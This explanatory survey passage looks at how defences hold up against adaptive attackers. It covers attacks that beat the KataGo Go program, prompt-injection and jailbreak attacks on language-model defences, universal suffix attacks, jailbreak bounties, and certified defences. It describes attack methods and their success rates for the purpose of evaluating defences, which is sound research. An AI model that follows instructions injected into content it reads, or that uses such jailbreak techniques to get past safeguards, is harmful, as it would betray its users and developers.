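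## What happened when defended systems met newly trained attackers?

Programs that play the board game Go provide some of the clearest evidence of how a system that resists one attacker will fare against the next. The rules of the game decide who won, so nobody needs a judge to recognise a failure.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network evaluates positions, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

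Researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, though the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins with the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late. Novices can easily learn to avoid losing this way.

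Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They considered Go a favourable case for the defender because KataGo is so strong, the rules leave an attacker few options each turn, and the defender knew which attack to prepare for. Their attackers couldn't see KataGo's weights but could use its network to evaluate any position. They trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of the defended program.

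### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08 per cent at first) from hand-written positions that showed the cyclic attack. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence had used. Its win rate rose to 92 per cent with a strategy only slightly different from the old one.

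Another attacker started from an early version of the original one, saved before it learned the cyclic attack. It found a different weakness. In certain positions KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack and of a newer cyclic attack to the practice positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

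The second defence came closer to the min–max objective, because the attacker kept learning too. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender.

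That percentage makes attacking look less computationally demanding than it was. Within the nine rounds, the attack side used 18 times as much computation as the defence side. The two figures are compatible because the defender's total evidently includes KataGo's original training.

Three of the nine rounds also made the defence look stronger than it was. After the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attacker trained against the latest defender did rather badly against it. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that the defence had worked. But the ninth attacker could beat all three of those defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers missed these weaknesses because they got stuck during training.

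The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

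### Why were most of the new attacks alike?

Apart from the gift attack, the successful attackers all used some version of the cyclic attack. The versions differ in the size and position of the ring, and especially in the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a human, who understands that a ring can be surrounded like any other group. KataGo seems instead to have learned to handle the particular rings in its training games, so a different arrangement of stones inside the ring defeated it again.

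Several of the attackers began as copies of earlier cyclic attackers, which explains part of the resemblance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker that won 81 per cent of games started from the early version that hadn't learned the cyclic attack and still ended up forming a ring. KataGo's developer identified the attacks the same way in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran them. The developer also advised against reading much into which variant a particular attacker uses.

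An attacker rewarded only for winning has no incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *GPT-Red*, where they trained a language model at OpenAI to attack other language models. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single opponent, but it learned to probe each opponent for its own weaknesses when it faced many different ones.

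It is less clear why KataGo has this blind spot. The vision transformer had it too, so convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which KataGo learns from games against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would account for the weakness in several other Go programs that learned the same way.

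A long run of similar attacks might mean that only one kind of weakness remains, or that one weakness is so easy to exploit that attackers never find the others. The gift attack shows that KataGo had at least one other weakness.

### Did the defences achieve anything?

The defenses made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and it had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days of computation. *Beyond the Board* reports that a cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. By contrast, the original attacker quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high search.

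However, the 4 per cent is one attacker's result, not an upper limit for all attackers. The ninth-round attacker, which had trained for longer, won 42 per cent of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits, 16 times as much search. If Tseng and colleagues had run only the first of these attackers, high search would have looked like a nearly complete defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

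An attack is adaptive if someone designs or trains it against the particular defence under test. Such tests follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Researchers had to relearn this with image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting doctored images, and for years afterwards researchers kept breaking newly published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models then went backwards, because developers tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with generic attack programs not tailored to them.

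"The Attacker Moves Second", a paper from October 2025, describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attacks used gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teaming. More than 500 people took part in the human red teaming through an online competition.

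Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. For example, the rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant defence was a filter called PIGuard, against which attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Attacks on MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time when it had full knowledge.

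Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so false alarms from an automated judge are unlikely to explain them. But they chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence and assumed ample computing power, so their figures are little evidence of the resources an attack would need. The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, which were tested on different benchmarks. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The human participants succeeded 100 per cent of the time, with a task counted as broken if anyone in the group broke it.

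In a partial replication, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small open models and took the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones, and on the other it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from the choice of tests, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most half the time, far less often than in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The two studies used different models and attackers, which is a good reason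 not to treat an attack success rate as a property of the defence alone.

### Defences that held up better

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied a simple defence called the Sanitizer, a separate language model that rewrites the output of the agent's tools to leave out suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o as the agent, no attacks succeeded on two of four public benchmarks, at most 0.3 per cent did on a third, and 16 per cent did on the fourth. The researchers attribute the 16 per cent mainly to how that benchmark counts successes.

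They then built a tougher test in three stages, each used only where the previous one had failed. The first stage used standard attacks, the second used more deceptive ones, and the third used a language model that had information about the defence and ten rounds to improve each attack. The Sanitizer's failure rate rose from zero to 30 per cent. PromptArmor, a rival defence with a published failure rate of 0.47 per cent on the same benchmark, failed 75.5 per cent of the time.

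The Sanitizer did fairly well, and much better than its rival, but the 30 per cent could not have been predicted from its clean results on the standard attacks. The true rate under attack could be higher, since the test allowed only ten rounds. It could also be lower for other kinds of task, since the staged test used only tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found these the easiest of the benchmark's four groups to attack, at least on a small model.

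Better results are reported for RETA, a defence by He and colleagues that trains a model to check that each action follows from the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on the two models. If every attack ran on the same 40 cases, those averages equal 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts per model. This is better evidence than KataGo's victories over its old opponents, because these attackers could adjust to the defence as they went. But RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves, and nobody has yet attacked it the way Nasr and colleagues attacked the other defences.

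An attacker may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, tried an attack program that learns by trial and error. Against most of the systems tested, the program never succeeded, so it got no feedback on which attempts were better. The paper doesn't count this as robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks, which seems right.

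### Stronger attackers in 2026

Hofer and colleagues changed only the language model that wrote the attacks, to measure how much the results depend on the attacker. When GPT-5 replaced the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-5 rose from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent. For universal attacks, which have to work across many tasks, it rose from 0.4 to 4.7 per cent. These rates are averages over single attempts. Over repeated attempts, the universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30 per cent of the tasks.

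OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, in games against several defending models that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red teamers had in the same scenarios, and it broke every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4 per cent in scenarios that the model had not trained on.

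That figure may not hold if GPT-Red trains against GPT-5.6 itself. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Further training against the defended system raised the Go attacker's success rate from 0 to 92 per cent. Some of GPT-5.6's protection did carry over to other attacks. It resisted every attack in a collection written by people for a 2025 competition. When tested on types of attack and scenario that OpenAI had kept out of its training, it resisted attacks between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the time, although errors in the tests make a perfect score impossible. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

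The most direct comparison of attackers is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It notes that attacks written by people have almost stopped working on the newest models, and that in one public competition they succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers had groups of AI agents search for attacks together and share notes. They tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent take an action unrelated to its task. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender resisted every attempt. The first four columns of results allow 150 queries per scenario and the last allows 320.

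| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon | 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

The bottom row shows that we may learn little about the next attacker from a clean result against earlier ones. Three attackers failed on all 100 scenarios. (A separate comparison gives 99.1 per cent for the third.) If the scenarios were a random sample, no successes in 100 would put an attacker's success rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but that bound would apply only to the attacker tested. The fourth attacker succeeded on 13 scenarios, and on 34 with more queries.

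The order of the defenders hardly changes from column to column, so a developer could have used even the weakest attacker to find the most robust model. But results from that attacker couldn't predict how often the model would fail against stronger ones.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections Google normally places around its models and asked only for harmless actions. A model might resist more if it recognised an action as dangerous. The rates therefore measure how well the models ignore instructions from the wrong source, not how often a deployed agent would do harm.

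### Does every defence fail eventually?

A dozen broken defences can't prove the universal claim that every defence can be broken. Nasr and colleagues draw a narrower lesson. A defender's evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and its best possible outcome is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility of a successful defence. They found that defending KataGo against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it robust.

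In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had a language model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. Five defences relied at least partly on a model to recognise or resist the attack. None was fully compromised in the first 25 rounds, but all five had suffered a critical leak by round 277. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, without relying on a model's judgement, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defences.

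When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.3, so the combination protected all three secrets. This result is more favourable than their statement that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke.

The filter's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program ran almost the same check as the filter, searching each answer for the exact text of a secret. An answer that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and still counted as safe. The filter does guarantee that no answer contains the forbidden text word for word, whatever the attacker types. A programmer can establish that by reading the filter's code, without running any of the 15,000 attacks.

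## Do universal and transferable attacks make the search small enough to finish?

KataGo's attackers kept winning with versions of one trick, and a single string of text can sometimes defeat a language model's safeguards on many requests. If most failures come from a few shared causes, a finite attacker might find all of those causes, and the developer might remove them, without anyone trying 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

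### One attack for many requests

Let x be a harmful request and a an attack, such as a suffix, so that x + a is the prompt the model receives. An attacker can break every request, perhaps with a different attack each time, if

for every x there is an a such that Bad(x + a).

A universal attack exists if

there is an a such that, for every x, Bad(x + a).

Only the order of the quantifiers has changed, but a universal attack is much harder to find. Suppose there are three requests and three suffixes, and each suffix breaks a different request and no other. The attacker can break every request but has no universal attack. (In practice, researchers call an attack universal if it works on most requests of some kind.) Transfer involves the same change of order, with models in place of requests. An attack is transferable if the same a also works on models other than the one the attacker found it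 on.

Attackers can find a universal or transferable attack once and reuse it. Testers can find a universal attack using almost any request, and may find a transferable one using a cheap model. But proving that a model has no universal attack would fall far short of proving it safe, since a different attack could still work on each request.

### How far do attacks carry over?

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one faint pattern for each of six image-classifying networks and added it to photographs they had not used to compute it. The pattern changed the network's answer on 78 to 94 per cent of these photographs, depending on the network. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks more than half the time.

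*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, reports similar attacks on text. Some targeted systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding a short trigger cut accuracy from about 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They optimised suffixes on small open models, then tried them on commercial ones. When they could try several suffixes per request, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to more than 80 per cent of requests, but Claude 2 to only about 2 per cent. The GPT-3.5 result shows that a few suffixes together covered most requests, not that any single suffix did.

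Attack success rates against the strongest models now seem lower. Hofer and colleagues' universal attacks on GPT-5 rarely succeeded in a single attempt, but these were prompt injections, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of what happens inside language models when suffixes transfer, reviews explanations from earlier work on images for why attacks transfer. One is that different networks learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that help classify ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to change.

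*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports a similar explanation for text. It compares 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Two models count as similar if prompts that lie close together in one model's internal representation also lie close together in the other's. Very similar models always shared many of their jailbreak weaknesses. Some dissimilar models did too, so an unusual design does not guarantee protection against attacks developed on other models.

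A developer can't reverse this inference and conclude that a model is safe because a tester found no attack on a smaller relative. That conclusion would require every attack on the larger model to work on the smaller one, and proof that the smaller one had no failures. Knowing that attacks on the smaller model usually work on the larger one is not enough. Even failed transfer to the target is weak evidence of safety, because a new attack may still succeed, as happened with the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

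### Enough data, too many suffixes

Suppose we want to find every universal suffix of exactly 20 tokens. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by the open models on which Zou and colleagues developed GCG. There are

N = 32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

suffixes. For each one, we want to estimate the share of requests on which it produces a harmful answer, to within 5 percentage points. We also want 95 per cent confidence that all 10⁹⁰ estimates are that accurate at once.

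It seems that this should take an enormous number of requests, but it doesn't. Draw m requests independently from the distribution we care about, and imagine trying every suffix on the same m requests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that the estimate for one suffix is wrong by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of the N estimates is wrong by more than ε is therefore at most N times that. This is at most δ if

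m ≥ (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

Here ln N is about 207.5, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7 and 2ε² is 0.005, so 42,232 requests are enough. For a single suffix chosen in advance, 738 would be enough. Covering all 10⁹⁰ suffixes takes only 57 times as many requests as covering one, because the number of requests grows with the logarithm of N. Doubling the suffix length to 40 tokens squares the number of suffixes but only about doubles the number of requests.

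The obstacle is computation, because trying every suffix on every request would take about 5 × 10⁹⁴ runs of the model, or some 10⁷⁸ years at a billion runs per second. A tester could avoid most of these runs by dropping each suffix after a few failures, but even trying each suffix once would take 10⁹⁰ runs.

The 42,232 requests are still useful, because the guarantee covers any suffix an attacker picks, including one tuned on those requests. If GCG produces a suffix that works on 80 per cent of them, we can be confident that it works on at least 75 per cent of requests from the same distribution. So a tester with a modest set of requests can reliably measure how often any universal suffix someone has found will work. To rule out the suffixes nobody has tried, the tester needs to know enough about the model to eliminate huge numbers of them at once.

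### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

Developers can't try every suffix, so they pay people to look for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has done this for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that read a model's prompts and answers and block harmful ones. The filters are trained on examples that other models generate from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language.

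*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably extracts detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. The paper focuses on these jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct answers at many separate steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

Of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype, about 183 took an active part. They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

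No single attack worked on all ten questions, but each question was answered at that level of detail in some reports, the hardest in four and the easiest in more than 30. People who pooled their results could therefore have collected passing answers to all ten. Those answers may not have been very useful, because Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers had exploited the automated grading, for instance by being very long.

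The requirement to answer all ten questions is also strict. If an attack worked on 90 per cent of queries in the domain, and the ten questions were an independent random sample, it would succeed on all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Testers can therefore find no attack that meets this rule even when there are attacks that most people would call universal. In this case, there is some reassurance in the fact that no report contained answers to more than five questions when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

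One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. There is good reason not to count this as a failure of the filter, but a real attacker could still have used the error, and a certificate for the filter alone would not have covered it.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so later systems had to be far more permissive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four of them, this time using eight questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

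| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last-generation system checked prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt, and the two-stage cascade saves money by using a cheap filter to decide which exchanges need a better one. The production system replaces the cheap filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activations. It refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. (For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no jailbreak came close to an unguarded model's detail on every question, which is a stricter standard than half the detail.)

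The zero in the bottom row is the result of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. By Kaur's test, how much it should reassure us depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a system known to be unsafe, which we can roughly estimate from the earlier systems. The campaigns found universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system and the exchange classifier. They found none in the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the campaigns succeeded against two of the three systems now known to have universal jailbreaks. On that very small record, a clean result is about three times as likely for a system without a universal jailbreak as for a system with one. This makes the zero real evidence, though far from proof, that the system has no universal jailbreak.

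The production system also faced the fewest attempts. At the last generation's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. This calculation generously treats successes as independent random events, although many attempts are small variations by the same person. The production system may well be more robust, since adding a probe to a filter also caught more of a stored collection of attacks, but the count of universal jailbreaks alone can't establish that.

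### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, the effort required had risen sharply for some systems. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak.

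This improvement was uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Failing to find an attack in one domain is therefore weak evidence of safety in another, even for the same model. AISI also did not find that more capable models were generally harder to jailbreak. The developer's investment in safeguards seemed to matter more.

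In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its researchers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so nobody could tell from that test whether the update had removed the weakness or only blocked that jailbreak.

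FAR.AI, the institute behind the KataGo experiments, measures what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. Its July 2026 article *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that got a model to answer seven of Anthropic's eight questions would be universal by this standard but not by Anthropic's.

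FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. Finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. A high search cost doesn't show that no jailbreak exists, and FAR.AI itself calls the result "not a certificate of safety". The estimate also assumes a low-effort attacker. Against some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

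Other tests of Fable 5 gave similar results. SC Media reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, but that someone probably would eventually. These results are compatible with the hundreds of harmful completions that another attacker drew from Fable 5, because a model can fail on many requests even if no single attack works on all of them.

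Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", but this doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's proposed draft scale uses four factors: how many tasks a jailbreak unlocks, how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that worked on nearly every task could therefore fall below "critical" if it was hard to find and gave experts little help. The scale is probably a better guide to danger than a count of universal jailbreaks, but it makes clean results from different testers harder to compare.

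### Could an attacker find every cause?

FAR.AI's results also provide the best recent case for optimism. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and each class already had a defence in use somewhere. If all jailbreaks are like this, developers can address them one class at a time.

The search could then be quite small. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and had a program recombine them. Suppose there are 50 such blocks and every working jailbreak uses at most three. That leaves 20,875 combinations, and testing each one on 738 requests would take about 15 million runs. If none worked, and the assumption was true, no universal jailbreak would remain.

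The assumption plays the same role as the fault domain in conformance testing, and testing can't prove either one. FAR.AI's finding does little to support it, because a toolkit made from the parts of known attacks could hardly have found a weakness of an unknown class. There is also reason to doubt the assumption, since further testing of the previous generation of Constitutional Classifiers revealed two classes of attack that the system's separate checks on prompts and answers often missed.

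Many of these attacks worked because the filter evaluated an answer without its prompt. Instead of blocking the attacks one at a time, Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier, which evaluates both together. High-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by about half. This is how the hopeful argument is supposed to work, but a participant still found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours.

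Removing one attack doesn't show that no universal attack remains, because that claim is about every possible attack. The repair may also fix only part of the underlying weakness. KataGo, for example, learned to handle particular rings of stones but lost to slightly different ones. The repaired model is a new system, and old attacks may fail on it for reasons that don't apply to new attacks.

A developer might answer these objections by using many attackers, hoping that one will find what another misses. Suppose each of five attackers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a given kind of failure. If their misses are independent, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000, but if they learned from the same examples and miss the same things, the chance that all five miss it is still 20 per cent. The three Gemini attackers that never beat Kurakin and colleagues' strongest defender evidently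 missed the same failures, since a fourth attacker did beat it.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar overlap between filters. Two filters fine-tuned from language models tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe made more independent ones, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. This suggests that a red team should choose attackers that work in different ways, not just several models from one family. But the team can measure their overlap only on failures that at least one attacker has found, so the measurement leaves out any failures that all of them miss.

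## What do certified defences prove, and for which inputs?

A certified defence avoids the problem of choosing attackers. Its developer builds the system so that a limited number of runs on one input prove something about every permitted variation of that input, known as the perturbation set. The proof holds even against attackers with unlimited time, but only within the perturbation set, and for text these sets are narrow.

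### Voting over noisy images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any image classifier f into a classifier g that comes with a guarantee. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. It then runs f on the copies and returns the most common label.

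Suppose there are two labels, and f labels a noisy copy of x "dog" with probability p. An attacker changes the image by δ, whose length |δ| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ, so p may fall, but the old and new copies overlap so much that p can't fall far.

To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that say "dog" with probability p around x, the one that says it least often around x + δ divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary is then Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. Moving the image by |δ| brings it |δ|/σ standard deviations closer, so the probability of "dog" becomes

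Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

This is above one half, and "dog" still wins the vote, as long as |δ| is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Every image within that distance of x gets the same label from g. On this scale, a change of length 1 could change one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. If the attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than one level.

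Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. If f labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog", the evaluator can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only 1.9 even if f labels all 100,000 copies "dog", and it rises only to 2.2 if f does the same for a million copies.

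These finitely many samples cover infinitely many images because the defence has smoothness built in. The grid argument for continuous inputs needed a known limit on how fast the danger score can change. Here Φ⁻¹(p) can't change by more than |δ|/σ, whatever f is, and the developer knows σ, having chosen it. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels, unlike the number of grid points. However, the samples cover only the neighbourhood of one image, while the grid would have covered every possible image.

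A certified label may also be wrong. If g mistakes the dog for a cat, the proof guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. Cohen and colleagues therefore count an image only if its label is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 49 per cent of test images met this standard at radius 0.5 and 12 per cent at radius 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. More noise gives larger radii but obscures the picture, and the classifier used for radius 3 labelled only 44 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Later researchers strengthened the guarantees by using a second network to remove the noise before classifying.

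### Tracking ranges through a network

Bound propagation gives a guarantee without sampling. It starts with the range of values each input can take within the perturbation set and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. If the final range contains no failure, no input in the perturbation set can cause one.

Suppose x and y each lie between 1 and 2. One unit computes x + y, another computes x − y, and the danger score is the first output minus the second. The outputs range from 2 to 4 and from −1 to 1, so the method puts the score between 1 and 5. The score is actually always 2y, which never exceeds 4. If the system fails only when the score reaches 4.5, it is safe for all these inputs, but the method can't certify it because the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same inputs.

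Better versions keep track of some of these connections, but the excess still grows with each layer. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), the errors build up across a transformer's attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful. Exact methods avoid the excess but can't handle large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of none that had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 units.

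### Erasing what the attacker added

Adding a little noise has no obvious equivalent for text, but an attacker who adds a suffix to a harmful request leaves the request itself intact. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a defence called erase-and-check. The defence needs a filter that labels any text harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

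The proof is that, if the attacker has added at most d tokens, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the defence blocks that request with every suffix of up to d tokens. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover about 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes.

The certified detection rate was 92 per cent with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 per cent with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. These figures are the filters' accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, 520 for Llama 2 and 120 for DistilBERT, so Kumar and colleagues didn't need to run any attacks to obtain them. The erasing is essential, because without it GCG suffixes of only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

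The defence applies the filter's classifications to more prompts but doesn't make them more accurate. Even if the 120 requests were an independent random sample, we could only be 95 per cent confident that DistilBERT misses no more than 2.5 per cent of requests from the same source. It was also trained on requests from that source, so it may do worse on requests from elsewhere.

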